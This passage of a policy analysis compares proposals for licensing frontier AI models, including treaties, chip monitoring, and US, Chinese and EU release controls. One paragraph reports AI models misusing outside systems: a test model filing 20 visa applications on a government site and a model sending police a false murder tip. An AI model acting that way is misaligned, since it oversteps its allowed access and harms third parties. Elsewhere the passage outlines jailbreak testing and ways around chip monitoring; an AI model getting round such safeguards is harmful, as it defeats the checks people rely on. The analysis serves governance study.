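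A state that failed to meet the requirements would lose its certificate and, with it, much of its trade in AI. Members often hesitate to punish one another because doing so is costly, so Trager and colleagues suggest that each member should have to impose the trade restrictions to hold its own certificate. A government would then have to make a special effort to avoid punishing an offender. They admit that this version would be harder to launch and might collapse if one or two large markets left.

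Some evidence supports using trade in this way. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims but those with trade provisions did much better. The restrictions on chips look practical, since few companies can make them. The import ban looks much less practical, because customs officers can turn back an aircraft part but can't tell whether an unlicensed model wrote some of the code in a washing machine.

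The scheme also covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that private companies lead the field and that military arms control will take longer. A government could therefore avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

### A treaty that could pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would also cover military models. The earlier proposals it reviews suggest thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest would cover models 10,000 times smaller than the most lenient would. The paper's treaty would leave the threshold to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, such as CAISI, that test models.

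The institutes would test any model above the threshold several times during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff took safety seriously. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below set levels. If they found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to enforce a pause.

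The proposal is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, which suggests that a developer has to stop if the institutes are unsure. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, so a developer might be able to continue while they are undecided. Because the tests are so uncertain, this ambiguity could decide the outcome in a large share of cases.

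To find secret projects, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing each customer used. Governments would also trace chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres in satellite images, and carry out inspections. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method and devices built into the chips the least feasible.

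The treaty has two serious weaknesses. It makes each state responsible for enforcement but sets no penalty for a government that lets its own company continue. It also requires governments to trust one another's tests, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. American officials would have to accept a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. When the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, although five organisations together did similar work.

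### Forbidding large training runs

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which thinks building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They don't trust any regulator to recognise a safe superintelligence, so the draft limits training instead.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
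|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit. People could go on using them, but nobody could build a successor, which is a much stricter rule than requiring a licence for release.

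The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powers might join, and all members would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. The draft sets no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after years of demonstrated success in making AI systems do what people intend, which they accept might take decades.

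A state that broke the rules would first face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, another member could sabotage or bomb the data centre, and the rest would agree not to treat this as aggression. The draft also allows such attacks on countries outside the treaty. Those countries would have made no promise to refrain from retaliating, and some might have nuclear weapons.

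Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. A member can request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the executive council has to agree unanimously. They modelled this provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. The draft relies on other ways to detect violations by the two powers, including their intelligence agencies and asylum for whistleblowers. It would be simpler to deny a suspected state a vote on the inspection.

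### How inspectors could check training

These proposals rely on chips because chips are much easier to find than software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from very few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs most of them, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

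Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find existing chips and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep these clusters in declared buildings.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, and install tamper-proof cameras. They could make the operator declare each job, then rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model) does, so a cluster with slow connections can answer users' questions but can't easily train a new model.

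The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore break the approval rule quite easily but would struggle to train anything in the forbidden range.

The checks become less reliable as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and expect them to have great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. Someone could also split a training run among several small sites, though current methods make this inefficient.

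Better algorithms are a bigger problem. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could use about 4 × 10²¹ operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁴, which would be below the draft's threshold for approval. Sixteen H100s could do that in three days. Inspectors could lower the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

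MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. Compliance would be harder to verify than the number of chips in a building, because a few people with ordinary equipment can work on an algorithm in private. The draft proposes interviewing researchers and checking where they work. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint.

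Inference causes a different difficulty, because if existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors have to know what people are asking them to do as well as count training runs. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models weren't obviously good enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty would now probably need to monitor their use too.

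The technology for remote checks isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even if a government tried to tamper with them. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips switched off. Governments would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres, and the draft offers more automated checks at these sites and less physical access for inspectors.

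Even perfect monitoring of chips would reveal only how much computing went into a model. That is enough to enforce a ban on large training runs, but an authority deciding whether a particular model is safe to release would still have to test it.

### What the nuclear and aviation agencies can do

Politicians and AI companies often propose an international agency for AI like those for nuclear energy and aviation. But neither the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nor the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decides whether a particular reactor or airliner may operate.

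| | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Sets aviation standards and audits how states apply them | Checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons |
| What its staff examine | National laws, regulators and safety oversight | Nuclear sites, materials and records |
| Who licenses the product | National aviation authorities | National nuclear regulators |
| What follows a serious breach | Other states may restrict flights | The agency may refer the case to the UN Security Council |

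ICAO's audits matter because governments act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. States can also act without waiting for ICAO, as Britain did in 2015, when it stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai.

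Trager and colleagues base their certification scheme largely on this system. It suits products that travel, because a country can refuse entry to an aircraft from a badly regulated state. Countries would find it much harder to keep out a model, because people can use it without it physically entering the country.

The IAEA has more intrusive powers. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and containers. The agency is the better precedent for monitoring chips. But it can't punish anyone itself, and the Security Council's permanent members can veto action against themselves or their allies.

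The treaty behind those inspections has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but it hasn't stopped every country that wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and later left. People who mainly fear AI-assisted terrorism might consider a similar record a success, since fewer dangerous models would mean fewer attacks. But MIRI believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case even one country acting as North Korea did would be too many. This is why its draft proposes powers that go so far beyond the IAEA's.

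Both agencies also benefit from the great powers' shared interests. The nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and every government wants aircraft to land safely. Trager and colleagues concede that the powers' interests in AI differ more, because some might use inspections to learn what their rivals' best companies can do.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and power

A government might object to letting foreigners decide what its companies may build. Certification largely avoids this objection because each state writes its own law and runs its own regulator. But under MIRI's draft, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model for slightly more than a week on 16 chips would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built in one country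 would threaten all the others. That may justify limits on the largest training runs, but it is a weak reason to require foreign approval for such a small one.

Inspections could also spread the knowledge they are supposed to contain. Under MIRI's draft, a developer would show inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors couldn't take away any storage devices, but they could remember the algorithms they saw. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so each could see a great deal of the other's work. Trager and colleagues reduce this danger by letting only the home regulator examine a company closely, but this gives other countries less assurance because they have to rely more on that regulator's word.

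Some critics fear that an international authority would concentrate power. The draft would give two governments, one of them a one-party state, control over the world's most advanced computing. It would also have governments track AI researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for some international control, but it doesn't show that only two countries should exercise it. Trager and colleagues suggest a board with reserved seats for the leading AI states and places for other countries, independent experts and civil society.

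Barnett and Scher (2025) also acknowledge this danger in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda. They compare an international halt with an American national project, light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for a lasting bad political order. These ratings are their own judgements and assume that the halt works.

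The United States and China may not trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Advocates reply that rivals sign arms-control treaties precisely because they don't trust each other, and that American and Soviet negotiators agreed on detailed inspections of nuclear missiles. Unlike missiles, however, large training runs support a valuable industry, which a government would lose by giving them up. Barnett and Scher suggest building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work, and deciding later whether to use it. A government could support that without believing that a halt was necessary.

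### What governments agreed in 2026

No government had agreed to international approval of models by early December 2026, but the United States and China had started to discuss related subjects. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported on 21 September that officials had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November, which ChinaTechNews (2026) called the Super Intelligence Dialogue in *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence' dialogue*.

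The US-China dialogue could eventually affect model releases. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the two countries agreed on even a few tests, each could better interpret the other's results, as the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would require. Neither country has promised to delay the release of a model that fails.

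Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

The United States was also organising its partners against Chinese competition. In mid-November it joined eight of them in an effort to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Because these nine governments already cooperate on supply chains, they could later make safety rules a condition of trade, much as Trager and colleagues propose. But China would have little reason to accept standards from a group formed partly to guard against it, and both the conditional treaty and MIRI's draft depend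 on China's participation.

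## How the United States, China and the European Union already control releases

No international body approves frontier models, but the United States, China and the European Union (EU) can each keep a model off their own market. China reviews chatbots before their public release, mainly for political content. The EU lets developers release models without prior approval but can demand a withdrawal later. The US Congress has passed no law on the subject, yet in June 2026 the government took one company's best models offline and persuaded another company to hold back its own.

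| | Must the developer wait for permission? | What do officials mainly examine? | How can they stop a model? | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not by law, but officials have asked companies to wait | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Export controls | No |
| China | In practice, yes, for services open to the public | Political, discriminatory and unlawful content | Withholding the filing or suspending the service | Mostly |
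| European Union | No | Large-scale risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, backed by fines | Yes |

### The American order of 2 June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. By early May the White House was considering a federal review of such models before launch. Ticong (2026) reported in *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* that the review might not include the power to stop a release. On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI test their unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing so.

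A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three main steps:

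1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

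The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month to release its model to the public. It also couldn't sue if officials took longer than 30 days, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might not qualify as a covered model.

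The order's well-known disclaimer of licensing provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. It doesn't prevent officials from restricting models under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

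Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

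The order formally restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody worldwide. European customers lost Fable because the American government had objected to it. A company that already knew its customers' citizenship might have been able to keep serving Americans, so export controls could be a less dependable way to stop a release than this case suggests.

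The directive gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the government recalled a model for something that competing models could also do. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

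On 26 June the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but didn't mention any change for Fable, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke those commitments.

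Anthropic published its commitments under the arrangement. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance national security capabilities, and to the safeguards meant to contain them. It also promised to report serious ways around those safeguards and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

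According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes the original suspension harder to understand, since the government's own testers apparently thought well of the safeguards that prompted it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about foreigners' access.

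The directive lasted 18 days, less than the months that many people expect a regulator to take. This may be partly because Anthropic had one urgent case and the attention of a cabinet secretary. An agency with dozens of applications could not give each developer the same attention.

The episode also showed that there was no common scale for judging jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one that would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. The government could at least use such a scale to explain why it had acted against one company and not another.

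### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). He also said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day.

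The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol was the most powerful, but OpenAI described the mid-priced version, Terra, as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Withholding Terra could not have kept much new ability from attackers, although it did deny them a cheaper version of what they had. A formal review would probably have had to consider each version separately, but the informal one delayed all three while the chosen companies got a head start on their competitors.

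In a blog post quoted by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI, which had complied, objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". It complained that the process kept the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, the Commerce Department cleared a wide release on 8 July. That was 12 days after the preview began, though officials had seen OpenAI's plans before then.

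### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline in Trump's order fell on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished on time, but the administration did not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Public information about the framework comes mainly from leaks. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open-weight models, which makes some sense for a process built on choosing who gets access, because a developer can't choose who downloads its weights. But a company could then avoid the review by releasing a model with open weights, the form that is hardest to control.

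The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, and officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", according to The Next Web. The framework is not classified. Keeping some test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do well on them. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories had complained about the secrecy. The three companies that saw a draft could plan their releases around it, while a newcomer might not know that its model was covered until it asked.

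The order does not require the NSA to announce which models it has designated, or anyone to announce when a review ends, so a launch in October or November doesn't show whether officials approved the model, tested it without asking for changes or never saw it. On 4 December Hashim and colleagues still described approval before release as the administration's current approach, which suggests that the practice outlasted the summer.

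### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September the White House turned from individual models to how companies manage risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which concentrates on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that courts could do little to enforce it.

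A new task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, took over the follow-up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused outside systems, the SI Force said companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

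The SI Force called this reporting duty "not optional", but its statement cited no law and named no penalty. A company that ignored it would risk angering the government, and after June it could reasonably fear a response much more serious than a phone call. Still, an official's demand is less useful than a statute when a company disputes what counts as an incident or how soon "immediately" is.

On 15 October the SI Force adopted its charter and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

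In early December the six signatories accepted their first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in its place. By 31 December 2026 each company should have:

- formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hired an external auditor;
- announced a timetable for technical safety controls.

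By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord is voluntary. A company can meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, and it can release a model before the audit is complete. The accord could improve safety within companies, but it does not give officials a new way to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to sell.

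### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's actions since April together function as a licence. Officials decide what a model must achieve, who gets early access and when everyone else may have it. Other companies saw from the export controls on Anthropic what could happen to them, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was hardly a free choice. The administration maintains that its framework is voluntary and can point to the order's disclaimer. OpenAI likewise presented its preview as part of its continuing work with the government.

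The administration is right that developers have no general legal duty to get authorisation before release. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June without needing a licence, and it would have stayed on sale if the government had done nothing. OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June if officials had not asked it to wait. In both cases, the default was that the release would go ahead unless the government intervened, as in a system with block orders.

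That changed once officials intervened. After 12 June, Anthropic could not give foreign nationals access until the Commerce Department agreed, so they had no access while the department did not respond. OpenAI was in much the same position during its preview, although it was under no formal order. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, a phrase that would also describe a licensing official's work.

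The most accurate description is therefore voluntary review backed by a discretionary power to block. For a large American company that officials have told to wait, this is almost as restrictive as a licensing requirement. It is much less restrictive for a developer that officials have not noticed, and it apparently does not cover open-weight models. The term "de facto licensing" fits the treatment of two companies in the summer better than the situation of the whole industry in December.

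The arrangement also gives companies fewer protections than a good licensing law would. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Officials do not have to publish a standard or compare similar products. Many fears about political misuse of a licence apply at least as strongly to this arrangement.

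### China's filing system

China's system began as a registration requirement. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. This was a notification rule, since the service was already running. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, kept the filing and added a security assessment for generative services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include public chatbots.

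The filing works as a licence, because a new chatbot stays closed to the public until the CAC approves it. The official term is still "filing", and the Interim Measures do not describe it as a licence, but regulators began to withhold approval until a model's safety and politics satisfied them, as Loesel describes. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first approvals came through.

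A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 explains what a developer has to show. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern threats to the state and to "core socialist values", and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters, such as medical advice. The tests have numerical pass marks:

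- The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer, including questions about Chinese history, culture and politics.
- People check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

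A national standard with a similar approach replaced this document in November 2025. The limit on refusals is sensible, because a developer could otherwise pass by making its chatbot avoid every difficult subject. The pass marks also give companies a definite target, which the American framework and most of the bills in Congress lack.

They would be far too lenient for the dangers that worry Western supporters of a licence. If a model wrongly answers 5% of requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent, somebody who rephrases the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. This matters less for political content, where the authorities mainly care about what ordinary users will see, than for help with a pathogen, where one good answer to one determined person could be enough.

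The 2024 document urges developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. Some of these risks would fall under its broad categories of national security and terrorism, and a developer that already filters such content may reduce the danger a little. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length, but it is guidance and creates no separate approval for catastrophic risk.

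The authorities have 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once they have a complete set of documents. The Interim Measures set no separate deadline for the security assessment, and the application goes to a provincial office before it reaches the national one. Even so, the CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

Those figures show that a government can run a high-volume approval system, but much of the work is checking answers against known political and legal limits. Working out whether a new model can plan a cyberattack takes different skills and probably more time. The CAC publishes the names of services that completed the filing. Without similarly complete records of refusals and test results, outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally or how many applicants give up.

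The Interim Measures also apply only to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and internal use, and were not designed to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights for people in other countries. The filing gives the Chinese government a veto over what its citizens can use, but much less control over what a Chinese model might do abroad.

### The European Union's powers after release

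The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing general-purpose models, partly because it builds on European product law. Under that law, manufacturers usually check that their own products meet the rules, and authorities police the market afterwards. Independent bodies must first assess certain products, such as many medical devices, and the Act requires the same for some high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added binding duties for developers of these models, despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy to rely on codes of conduct.

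The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but none of these duties requires it to wait for the Commission's approval before release.

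A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It requires every signatory to examine four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are much closer to what advocates of frontier regulation have in mind than China's list is. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, so the office can start examining the model that day, but the company decides whether to release it.

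The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, using the developer's interface or the model's source code. It can do an evaluation when the documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

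Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal doesn't include this condition, though every measure must be necessary and appropriate. A developer could argue in court that the Commission should try a milder measure first, and would probably have a good case unless the danger was urgent.

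Although the law calls it a "request", a developer that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The procedure gives developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer binding commitments as an alternative to a restriction. Before imposing a restriction, the Commission should normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can waive this if the matter is urgent. The standards and the procedure are public, and they apply to every developer that sells in the EU, including those in America and China.

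The larger doubt is whether officials can act quickly. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and a company can keep selling its model while officials examine it. Developers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. A company that earned little in Europe might also leave the EU market rather than change its model. That would satisfy a request to withdraw the model there, but customers elsewhere could keep using it.

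## Whether a regulator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one in time

The European Commission can seek the withdrawal of a model after somebody discovers that it is dangerous. A licensing agency would have to discover the danger before release, often within weeks, and without holding back too many safe models. Tests can show fairly reliably that a model has a dangerous ability, because the tester can watch it succeed. It is much harder to show that a model lacks such an ability, or that its safeguards will hold, and a developer applying for a licence would have to show one or the other.

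### What a reviewer can examine

A capability evaluation sets the model a dangerous task, or a harmless imitation of one, and records how far it gets. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can evidently take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in. This doesn't prove that it could break into a well-defended network, such as a bank's, because the simulation has no defenders and no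 penalty for setting off alarms. Ten failures would have proved even less about what the model can do, because the testers might have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

For biological weapons, testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do a relevant task with the model than without it. The US government has no settled method for this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of guidance on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

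Tests of safeguards measure how well a model and its filters resist people who try to get around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety published with the model, describes two designs. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts, half of them from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training. In the other, the attacker adapts to each answer, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be beaten, but a clean result shows only that these attackers failed with the resources they had. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that passed in January could therefore have failed in March without any change to the model.

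The training record covers the data, the computing power, the behaviour that the developer rewarded and any accidents during training. It can reveal facts that are hard to learn from the finished model, such as whether the developer removed material about pathogens. But nobody can work out a model's abilities from its training data alone, and a user with the weights may be able to restore what the developer left out. When UK AISI examined this kind of filtering in open-weight protein models, it found that the method was effective but that further training might undo it.

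A safety case combines this evidence into an argument that a model is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for the simplest kind, in which the developer argues that the model can't carry out cyberattacks at all. That argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI says that Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a safety case for Astra, OpenAI has to argue that the model's safeguards and monitoring will work, and the case can be no stronger than the tests of those safeguards. Safety cases are useful to a regulator mainly because they set out the developer's reasoning, so that an expert can look for weak steps.

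### How the tester's choices change the result

An evaluator has to decide how much computing a model may use on each task, usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the best models, the length of cyber task that they could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. About 8% of the tasks in the narrow cyber suite needed at least 10 million tokens.

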